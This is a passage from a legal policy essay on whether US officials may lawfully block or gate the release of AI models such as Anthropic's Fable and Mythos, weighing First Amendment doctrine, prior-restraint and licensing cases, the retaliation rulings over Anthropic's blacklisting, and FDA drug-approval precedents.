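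TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI developers exercise similar editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's guardrails. Barthold gave more specific examples, such as whether a chatbot has a sense of humour and how strongly it pushes back when a user seems wrong. A developer that trains its model to argue against racism has chosen what the model should say.

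In her concurring opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether this reasoning extends to decisions that people leave to AI. She imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which ones qualify, and she asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has then made an expressive choice. Her doubt applies even more strongly to a chatbot. Its developer may have chosen a polite tone but did not choose what the model told a particular customer about Roman history. A newspaper's owner does not choose every sentence in the paper either, but human reporters make those choices.

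Courts are still working out how far *Moody* extends. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes a February ruling that relied on *Moody* to suspend Virginia's daily time limits for children. In August, Judge Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) denied requests by TikTok, Meta and Google to suspend California's restrictions on personalised feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticised the ruling for protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. Under that approach, a developer's rule against racist answers would have more protection than the automated process that produces all the model's other answers.

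The argument from the developer's choices is also weak against a veto based on hacking ability. Officials can say that Anthropic may give Fable any opinions and sense of humour it likes, as long as Fable does not help people break into networks. The argument would be stronger against gating that required the model to refuse to discuss certain subjects, because officials would then be changing the developer's editorial choices directly.

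### The model's answers

A chatbot's answers look like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Salib (2024) argues that they are nobody's, because the model has no constitutional rights and neither the developer nor the user knows what it will write. He acknowledges that other scholars disagree. Some attribute the answers to the programmers, and a few think a sufficiently complex AI might have rights of its own.

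Mark and Scher argue that a model's answers are the user's speech because people use language models to express themselves. This argument is strong for someone who asks for a campaign leaflet and hands it out. It is weaker for someone who asks Fable to find the bug in a program, since that person is seeking information rather than expressing something. It is weakest for AI agents, which take actions for their users. At the NetCaucus panel, Kate Ruane of CDT asked how the First Amendment could apply to an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. The argument is no stronger for an agent that breaks into a server.

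*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first ruling to address whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, but it left the question open. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company that made it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's answers. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but, drawing on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, declined to rule so early in the case that the answers were speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

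*Garcia* is therefore weak authority for the government. The court held only that the company had not yet shown why the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, leaving open whether it does. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, called the ruling a punt and argued that many such answers are protected speech.

Defamation cases point slightly the other way. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host had not met the First Amendment's demanding standard for defamation claims by public figures. She seems to have assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

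More such cases are under way. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360 reported in October that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a Florida lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. No ruling in 2026 seems to have settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

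### The users' right to read them

The strongest argument for First Amendment coverage may rest on listeners' rights and need no speaker. In *Lamont*, the 1965 case about communist mail, Americans could assert their own right to receive foreign propaganda even though the governments that sent it had doubtful constitutional rights. Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* relies on this case to argue that users can have a right to a chatbot's answers even though the chatbot has no rights. Barthold made the same point by noting that Americans have a right to read Aristotle's books, even though he is dead and was never an American.

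Mark and Scher object that a falling tree does not speak just because somebody hears it. The propaganda in *Lamont* also had a human author, and Aristotle meant what he wrote. But a chatbot, unlike a falling tree, can explain the causes of the First World War, and its reader can learn from the explanation, doubt it or repeat it to others.

Dobson Santiago accepts that this right needs a limit, because otherwise every rule about a talking product would become a free-speech dispute. He proposes that the First Amendment covers output that conveys ideas or information to people, but not the product's functional design. The Third Circuit used a similar distinction when it cited a case that treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them much like compasses. Under this distinction, an essay on free will would be protected, but a patch that a customer installs without reading probably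 would not.

A court would probably find that the First Amendment covers at least some of a general chatbot's answers. As EFF and CDT point out in their *Garcia* brief, without any protection the government might be able to ban chatbots that criticise the administration. If the answers are covered, a veto that takes the whole model offline restricts a great deal of speech, whether or not the model's weights count as speech.

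### What a model says and what it can do

How closely a court examines a block on a model's release depends largely on the government's reason for it. If no speech is involved, the court applies *rational basis* review, which requires only that the block be reasonably connected to a legitimate aim, and the government nearly always wins. If the government restricts speech because of its content, the court applies *strict scrutiny*. The government must then show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would work, which is usually very difficult.

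*Intermediate scrutiny* applies if the government restricts speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The government must have an important interest and must not restrict substantially more speech than it needs to in order to serve that interest. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted people to keep their cards so that the draft would run smoothly, regardless of what message they sent by burning them.

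| Why officials block the model | Likely test | What the parties would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| They dislike its answers about the President | Strict scrutiny | Very little, because the government would almost certainly lose |
| It can break into networks without human help | Intermediate scrutiny, or rational basis if the court finds no speech | Whether a narrower limit would work |
| It explains to users how to carry out an attack | Possibly strict scrutiny | Whether officials object to the information or to a tool |
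| Its developer used more than a set amount of computing power | Intermediate scrutiny or rational basis | Whether computing power is a good sign of danger |

The third row is the hardest, because what makes a chatbot dangerous may be what it tells people. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the 2010 terrorism case, human-rights advocates wanted to teach two banned groups to use international law peacefully. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct and so required only intermediate scrutiny. The Court disagreed, because whether the advocates broke the law depended on what they said. It applied a more demanding test, though the government still won. A developer could argue that a veto aimed at a model's explanations of security flaws also depends on what the model says.

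The government would rely on *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit reasoned that a program does not become speech just because someone has to click a button to start it. Attack code that Fable writes for a user to run does its damage without persuading or informing anyone, while a plain-English account of why a server is vulnerable can do harm only if a person reads it, understands it and decides to act. A veto is therefore easier to defend if officials base it on tests in which the model broke into networks rather than tests in which it answered exam questions about hacking.

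Officials might try to avoid First Amendment scrutiny by citing *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had closed a bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court held that the closure did not raise a First Amendment issue. Officials could argue that they are likewise shutting down a hacking tool, even if it also writes essays. But the prostitution in *Arcara* had nothing to do with selling books, whereas a model uses the same skill to explain a security flaw and to exploit it.

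As the Harvard Law Review essay observed, Commerce's June letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. That helps the government by making the letter look content-neutral. But the restriction's breadth hurts the government's case, because people lost Fable's help with poetry and tax questions along with its help with hacking. Under intermediate scrutiny, Commerce would have to explain why it could not have required better safeguards or limited only cybersecurity requests.

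### *TikTok v. Garland*

The leading case on national security restrictions that burden speech is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government argued that China could use the app to collect personal data from its roughly 170 million American users and secretly influence what they saw.

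The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the concern about data was unrelated to the content of TikTok's videos. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law because of that concern alone, so it did not have to decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda could also justify the law. It gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it was justified anyway.

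The decision helps a government that blocks a model for its hacking ability. Under it, officials can single out one company by name and make a very popular service unavailable, and still face only intermediate scrutiny. They can also act before a danger has caused harm. If a court accepted that Fable might help a foreign intelligence service attack the power grid, the government's interest in preventing such an attack would be at least as important as its interest in protecting users' data.

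But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at a different speaker would require a separate analysis. It allowed the government to single out TikTok because a foreign adversary could control the company and its users' data. Anthropic is American, and the government worried that foreigners might misuse its product. Many other American products, including rival models, carry that risk, so officials would have to explain why they blocked only this one.

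Congress had also written the TikTok law itself, after long investigations and failed negotiations over a security agreement. The justices deferred to Congress's judgement, but courts would not automatically defer in the same way to a letter from one cabinet secretary, particularly one sent without interagency review. ByteDance also knew that it could keep TikTok running by selling it, and had 270 days to do so. The June letter took effect at once and, as far as is publicly known, did not specify what fix from Anthropic would be enough.

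A domestic developer would therefore probably face the same level of scrutiny as TikTok but have a better chance of winning. The government's best response would be to block the model only until the developer fixed a documented flaw, and to leave harmless uses available where possible. If officials could not separate harmless uses from dangerous ones, they would need test results to show that.

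## When is a release restriction a prior restraint or retaliation?

If releasing a model is at least partly speech, a developer can also challenge a release veto as a *prior restraint*, an order that stops speech before it is heard. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. A developer can separately claim *retaliation* if officials punish it for criticising them. That claim does not depend on whether a model is speech, because the speech at issue is the developer's criticism.

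### Why courts distrust bans before publication

Distrust of prior restraints grew out of opposition to England's licensing of printers, which ended in 1695. A prosecutor who wants to punish a publication must prove a crime in court, after the public has been able to read it, while a censor only has to withhold permission. The censor also has a reason to be too strict, since people may blame him for approving something harmful but will rarely notice if he refuses something harmless.

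In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. Justice Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice White, who also voted for the newspapers, noted that the government might still prosecute them afterwards.

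The government would find it very hard to meet Stewart's test with a prediction that some foreign service might one day use a model to find software flaws. Evidence that attackers were about to use the model to shut down a power grid would be much stronger.

The government won a similar case eight years later. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories to figure out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical details. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions, and because wrongly allowing publication might help another country build the bomb.

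The injunction lasted about six months. On 16 September 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in its November issue.

*The Progressive* binds no other court, but it remains the government's best precedent for suppressing technical information before publication. It would be most useful against a model that could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon. A model that finds software flaws is harder to compare with a hydrogen bomb, and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI. Hansen's letter also shows that a ban on one source achieves little if others can produce the same thing. Anthropic made a similar point in June, saying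 that rival models could find the flaws that worried the government.

Mark and Scher distinguish *classic* prior restraints, such as a ban on publishing research, from *administrative* ones, such as a requirement to get approval before releasing a model. They think courts would presume a research ban unconstitutional but would probably uphold an approval system for models. They reason that an approval system comes with procedures that protect developers, so their conclusion depends on how well those procedures work.

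### What a licensing scheme needs

The basic requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, although Maryland agreed that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction and required three safeguards for film censorship:

- The censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time.
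- A court must be able to give a final decision promptly.
- The censor must carry the burden of going to court and of proving that the First Amendment does not protect the film.

These rules can work in national security cases too. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit considered FBI letters that demanded customer records from internet companies and barred the companies from disclosing the demand. The court suggested a timetable that would give a company about 10 days to object, the government 30 days to go to court, and the judge 60 days to decide.

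A licensing law must also limit the official's discretion. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public pavements, on any terms he considered "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court struck this down four to three in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988). It worried that newspapers would soften their coverage to stay in the mayor's favour, and that courts could not easily tell whether a refusal was political. The newspaper could sue without first applying for a permit. A developer could cite *Lakewood* to argue that it need not apply for an export licence before suing.

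The Court required fewer safeguards in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), where campaigners for legalising marijuana wanted to hold rallies in a city park. Chicago required a permit for any event with more than 50 people, whatever its message. The Court unanimously held that the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to content-neutral permit rules of this kind. The city still needed standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. Its rules met that test because they listed 13 grounds for refusal, required a decision within 28 days and made officials explain a refusal in writing.

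### A secret threshold, a 30-day review and an open-ended letter

The federal measures of 2026 fare poorly under these rules. Participation in the review under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary, so the first two rows below cover the case where officials have made it compulsory in practice.

| Measure | Short, fixed time | Prompt decision by a court | Burden on the government | Clear standards |
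|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber threshold | Sets no time limit | Provides for none | Officials need not prove anything in court | May guide officials, but developers cannot read it |
| Review of up to 30 days | Probably short enough for early access, but there is no deadline for general release | Provides for none | Officials need not go to court | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |
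| "Until further notice" letter | Fails | No APA review, though constitutional claims remain | Fails, because the developer must seek a licence | Fails on the public evidence |

The classified threshold is the least clear case. A secret number can still limit what officials do, and a judge could read it in private to check whether they had followed it. That would address part of the concern in *Lakewood*. But a developer that cannot read the threshold has to guess what will get its model blocked, and it may weaken harmless features to be safe. It also cannot easily argue that officials measured the wrong thing. Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself in *TikTok v. Garland*, said that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

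Thirty days is probably not too long in itself. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court over allegedly obscene imports and judges 60 days to decide. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), it rejected a Chicago film ordinance that let officials take 50 to 57 days before they went to court. The bigger difficulty is that, under the executive order, officials could keep negotiating over a model's general release after the 30 days ended, for as long as the developer felt unable to refuse. *Freedman* would require them to approve the model at that point or ask a judge to stop it.

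The letter of 12 June has the most serious problems. It told Anthropic to apply for licences "until further notice", according to the copy News Times quoted. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that two weeks later, in a second letter, Lutnick let selected users have Mythos 5 but kept the other requirements in force, again "until further notice". Commerce did not have to justify either letter to a judge, and the regulation it cited presumes that officials will refuse an application.

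Applying for a licence would not have solved this. Export rules give the agencies 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. In the *Bernstein* encryption case, the Ninth Circuit panel found that the 1990s export rules were an unlawful prior restraint, partly because an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President. The panel also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The opinion was later withdrawn and is not binding, but its reasoning fits the June letter well.

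Commerce also never published a standard explaining why it controlled these two models and not others. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing, and what guidance other developers could rely on. Commerce could fix this fairly easily. Mayer Brown suggested that once Commerce had identified the technical features that worried it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer would know the limit.

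### Is a cyber limit a rule about conduct?

The government would reply that these cases concern censorship, while a limit on hacking ability is a safety rule, much like the requirement that aircraft have safety certificates even if they carry newspapers. *Lakewood* supports this argument, because the Court said that ordinary laws such as building codes do not raise the same problem. A city can require a newspaper to get a building permit for its printing plant, since such permits rarely give officials a useful way to control what the newspaper prints. In *TikTok*, the Court did not treat the law as a prior restraint, even though the law could shut down the whole service.

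This is a strong argument for requiring a published test for every powerful model. If the test measures whether a model can break into a network on its own, the result does not depend on the views in the model's output, and officials have little room to favour developers they like.

The government's position is weaker when officials can choose which models to block and when to lift the block. A developer that needs their goodwill for every launch may hesitate to criticise them or to release a chatbot that does. The Court saw the same danger in an Ohio mayor's power over newspaper vending boxes. *TikTok* does not resolve this concern, because Congress named the company in the law and did not have an official license apps one by one.

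A court might well choose the middle course and apply *Thomas*. Officials would then not have to sue each time they blocked a model, but they would still need clear standards and a decision that a judge could effectively review. The 30-day review could probably meet that test if it had published criteria, a deadline for general release and written reasons. The June letter probably could not, even if the court accepted that Commerce was concerned only about hacking.

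### The retaliation ruling for Anthropic

A developer claiming retaliation does not have to show that its product is speech. In the blacklisting case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing that activity, and that the activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in the response.

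Anthropic's protected activity was its public criticism of the Pentagon's position. Amodei published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January, gave an interview to the *New York Times* on 12 February, and publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The government argued that speech connected with a contract negotiation has no protection. Judge Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing how far the government should use powerful AI, which matters to the public whether or not a contract is at stake.

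The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with the company, and 38 people who work in AI told the court that the measures would chill professional debate.

Lin relied mainly on what officials had written as evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Under Secretary Michael complained in a memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen as the company used the talks for its own "public relations" and grew more hostile "through the press". Hegseth had also announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's statement, before the formal process had begun. Lin thought this made little sense unless he wanted to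 make an example of the company.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it could have. It argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. It added that officials who wanted revenge would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements.

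Lin rejected this rebuttal for three main reasons. First, the government's own lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. Second, the restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years, and nobody recorded any distrust until the dispute became public. Third, she found that officials were punishing Anthropic in public for its criticism while they continued trying to reach a deal by email.

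The government also asked the court to apply the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which gives it more leeway when it manages its own employees and contractors. Lin held that the test did not apply because the measures reached private dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. She added that the government would have lost even under that test. This part of the ruling would help a developer facing a release veto, because officials who block a product from the public are regulating it, not managing a contract.

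### The opposite answer in Washington

The D.C. Circuit majority found no retaliation in the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning at length. Judge Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that its exclusion was a serious penalty, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a large contract despite the company's well-known views, had kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only after the company finally refused to allow all lawful uses. Katsas thought that Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether the action was lawful and that Hegseth's post was mostly about the refusal. Judge Henderson did not reach the question.

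The timing does not show which court was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them. The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. A supplier's refusal to allow certain military uses is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop using its product, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only that kind of exclusion. That refusal does not explain why the federal housing finance agency also had to drop Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for unrelated work. Lin was reviewing those measures too, and her inference seems stronger for them.

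The courts also described the burden of proof differently. Katsas wrote that the challenger must prove that its speech caused the government's action. Lin first required less of Anthropic, then made the government prove that it would have acted anyway. A developer with mixed evidence of the government's motive would do better in California unless the full D.C. Circuit rehears the case and changes the result.

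### Was the June letter retaliation?

By June, Anthropic could point to more protected activity. It was suing the administration in two courts, and Amodei had warned that month about "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in AI regulation. The letter also plainly harmed the company. As with the blacklisting, the dispute would be over whether the government acted because of the protected activity.

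In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown thought the letter looked like retaliation. She cited Axios's report that Anthropic had told the government about Fable several times before the launch and nobody had objected. She also asked why flaws too dangerous for a British or Japanese user were safe in the hands of every American. EFF pointed out that models with similar hacking skills faced only voluntary testing. Hegseth also publicly connected the two disputes in a post celebrating the letter.

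But the controls also followed warnings about jailbreaks from Amazon "and other companies", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Those warnings had nothing to do with Anthropic's opinions. Lutnick sent the letter three days after Fable's launch and more than three months after Amodei's February statement, so the launch is the more likely trigger. His stated reason concerned foreign military intelligence, and no published part of the letter criticises Anthropic's views. Anthropic had earlier described Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release, which gave officials a reason to take a reported jailbreak seriously.

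The government's later conduct also helps its case. Officials talked to Anthropic every day and withdrew the controls within weeks, while the February measures were meant to be permanent. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a launch, which suggests its concern extended beyond Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order and a threat of prosecution after its launch.

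Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and critic of the letter, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Just Security noted speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic and said Commerce could end that speculation by publishing its reasons.

On this evidence, a court probably would not infer retaliation, even in California. Lin distinguished *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim over an executive order that had a legitimate security purpose and no hostile language. The Ninth Circuit did not think hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were enough. The June letter looks more like that order than Hegseth's February post.

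The public evidence is thin, but Anthropic would not have been limited to it. Lin noted that courts in the Ninth Circuit typically let challengers seek further evidence on constitutional claims that differ meaningfully from their APA claims. Anthropic could have asked for messages between Commerce, the Pentagon and the White House in the days before the letter, and for any discussion of why officials did not act against rival models. The claim would be far stronger if Anthropic found a memorandum in which Lutnick's staff complained about its lawsuits or press coverage, as Michael did in his.

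## What does drug and device approval at the FDA show?

No court has ruled on a federal decision to block an AI model, but courts have reviewed the Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines for decades. The FDA can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power in two steps. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required makers to show the FDA that new drugs were safe. A maker could normally start selling a drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA approves it and required makers to show that it works as well as that it is safe.

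### How the FDA refuses a drug

To get a new drug approved under 21 U.S.C. § 355 (*New drugs*), a company must show that it is safe and effective. The company must give the FDA full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA can refuse approval without showing that the drug is dangerous. It can refuse because the tests were inadequate, the results do not show that the drug is safe, or it has "insufficient information" to decide. It can also refuse for lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts.

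The list of grounds for refusing a drug limits the FDA too. If none applies, the agency must approve the drug, even if officials dislike the company or its politics. Anthropic had no comparable list in June, so it could not show that it had met every requirement and was entitled to sell.

The FDA has 180 days either to approve a drug or to offer the company a hearing. If the company asks for a hearing within 30 days, it should begin within another 90. The company has 60 days to challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The drug stays off the market during the appeal unless the court orders otherwise.

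In practice the process is less formal. Under *Refusal to approve an NDA* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA first sends a "complete response letter" and issues a formal refusal only if the company then asks for a hearing. Most companies do more work and apply again. The Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973) that the FDA can skip the hearing if the company's evidence plainly cannot meet the legal standard.

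Courts may not enforce a statutory deadline even when the FDA is breaking it. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the D.C. Circuit found that the agency was missing a 180-day limit for decisions on generic drugs but refused to order faster ones, because that would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. A similar deadline for AI models might not help a developer much unless the law also said what happens when officials miss it.

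A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after sending the FDA the required information, unless officials stop it. Executive Order 14409 sets no such default for the end of its 30-day review.

The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a *clinical hold*, usually because the drug poses an "unreasonable risk" to the people taking it. The agency must confirm the hold in writing and specify the information it relied on. If the company asks in writing to resume, the FDA must give it a decision with reasons within 30 days. This may be the best model for a short pause on an AI release, since officials can act immediately but must soon justify their decision.

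The FDA regulates medical devices less strictly if they pose less risk. A pacemaker normally needs full approval, a device similar to one already on sale can go through a shorter review, and a simple bandage needs neither. The FDA has let companies sell more than a thousand devices that use AI, such as software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Since 2022, a maker has also been able to get planned changes approved in advance, so it can retrain its software within agreed limits without applying again each time. That would suit AI developers, who update their models far more often than a drug company changes a pill. But the FDA judges each device for a stated use, and a model like Fable has thousands of uses.

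### Withdrawing a drug in an emergency

The FDA must normally offer a hearing before it withdraws an approved drug. But if the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the health secretary can suspend it and offer an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary must make that decision personally. Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use this power, in 1977.

The drug was phenformin, which helped people with diabetes control their blood sugar. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an expert committee unanimously recommended taking phenformin off the market. In April 1977 a consumer group asked Califano to suspend it. The FDA heard from manufacturers and doctors at a public hearing on 13 May, and Califano issued his order on 25 July. By the FDA's estimate, phenformin was killing between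 4 and 60 patients a month, and the ordinary withdrawal process could take another six to twelve months.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to block the suspension, but Judge Corcoran refused in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977). The challengers argued that the danger could not be imminent because much of the data was old. Corcoran replied that a hazard need not be a sudden crisis, as long as serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary process could end. He added that the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after the May hearing. He also let Califano deal with phenformin before other drugs that might be equally dangerous.

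*Forsham* would help officials who suspended an AI model under a similar statute. They could act on a flaw that was already known, and without a precise forecast of harm, since the highest estimate of phenformin deaths was 15 times the lowest. But Califano had carefully considered how severe and how likely the harm was, what patients would lose if the drug disappeared suddenly, whether the FDA would probably withdraw it in the end, and whether anything else would protect the public. He rejected new warning labels because they would not reduce the drug's use quickly enough. Commerce published no comparable analysis of Fable, although some of these questions, such as what hospitals and security teams would lose, apply directly.

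| | Clinical hold | Imminent-hazard suspension | Commerce's June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | Usually an unreasonable risk to people in the trial | An imminent hazard to public health | An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, under the regulation Lutnick cited |
| What they must explain | The specific information behind the hold | The findings behind the order | No duty to disclose evidence, and Commerce published no test results |
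| How the company can respond | A written request, with an answer due in 30 days | An expedited hearing | A licence application, which officials presume they will refuse |

Califano also used what would now be called gating. He gave most patients 90 days to switch to other treatments and arranged a limited supply for the few who still needed phenformin. The statute mentioned neither step, but Corcoran thought the power to suspend a drug implied the power to do so gradually and with exceptions.

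In *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. FDA* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could ban a medical device but could not ban a single use of it. The agency had banned electric shock devices for treating people who injure themselves or attack others, while leaving similar devices legal for other purposes. Congress gave the FDA the power to ban individual uses the following year. A law that only let officials "suspend" a dangerous AI model might therefore leave it unclear whether they could block only its cybersecurity features.

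A statute's wording also affects how much evidence officials need. For provisionally approved food colours, Congress let the FDA act whenever "necessary to protect the public health". In 1976 the FDA ended Red No. 2's provisional approval after Soviet studies linked the dye to cancer in rodents and the agency's own flawed study could not show that it was safe. The court upheld the decision, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Certified Color Mfrs. Ass'n v. Mathews* notes that this wording set a broader standard than the "hazard" language in pesticide law. Officials with only one disputed report of a jailbreak would much rather rely on the food-colour wording than on the drug wording.

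### Emergency contraception and political pressure

Good procedures can help a court detect political influence on a decision, even though they do not prevent it. Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 24 hours of sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In 2001, 66 organisations petitioned the agency to let women of any age buy it without a prescription, and in 2003 an expert committee voted 23 to 4 in favour. The FDA nonetheless required a prescription for everyone until 2006, when it lifted the requirement for women aged 18 and over.

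In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Korman found that the FDA had not made its decision in good faith. There was evidence that the White House had pressed its commissioner, and that he had ruled out unrestricted sales before his scientists finished their reviews. The agency seemed to have timed its announcements to help two acting commissioners win Senate confirmation. It had also rejected its committee's advice, which it had followed on every similar application for a decade. To prove improper influence, a challenger must show that politicians intended to make the agency consider a factor irrelevant under the statute, and that they succeeded. Korman told the FDA to reconsider the petition and, in the meantime, to let 17-year-olds buy the drug.

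In 2011 the FDA's scientists and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that a one-pill version of the emergency contraceptive Plan B was safe to sell without a prescription to all ages. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled them the same day. She said the maker's studies lacked data on the youngest girls who could become pregnant, although the FDA had told the maker that the studies did not need a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds. Five days later the agency rejected a 2001 petition for nonprescription sales for the same reason.

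This time, in *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Korman ordered the FDA to grant the petition within 30 days rather than simply asking for a better explanation. He found that Sebelius's decision was "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He did not defer to her because she had no scientific expertise and had not explained why she was departing from the agency's policies.

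A developer could use these rulings if a cabinet secretary blocked its model after government testers had cleared it. But the Plan B challengers could compare the handling of that drug with ten years of ordinary FDA practice. AI testing has no such history, so a developer would struggle to show that officials had departed from their normal procedure.

The rulings also have limited authority. Korman was a trial judge, and the government dropped its appeals. In the 2019 census case, the Supreme Court was more tolerant of political motives than Korman had been. The drug statute gives the decision to the Secretary, so Korman only doubted that Sebelius had the power to overrule the FDA. If a law gave the Commerce Secretary the final word on AI models, he could probably disagree with his testers as long as he gave a reason that the evidence supported.

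The maker, Teva, never went to court. It agreed with the FDA to sell the one-pill version without a prescription to women aged 15 and over. In a second *Tummino v. Hamburg* opinion, Korman (2013) complained that Teva might now get three years of exclusive sales as a reward for "playing along" with the government. Users and health organisations brought the case. They could sue because Congress had passed the prescription rules partly to spare the public needless restrictions. AI developers may also make a deal with the government rather than sue, so a statute that clearly protected customers' access could matter as much as one that gave developers a hearing.

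### Flavoured vapes and changing standards

Companies also need the FDA's permission to sell new e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 tobacco law, they must show that a product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a much vaguer test than the one for drugs. The FDA published guidance suggesting that companies might not need long-term studies. It then rejected applications for more than a million flavoured products, mainly because the companies lacked strong evidence that sweet flavours helped adult smokers enough to outweigh the risk of attracting children. By January 2025 it had authorised only 34 e-cigarettes, all tobacco- or menthol-flavoured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*.

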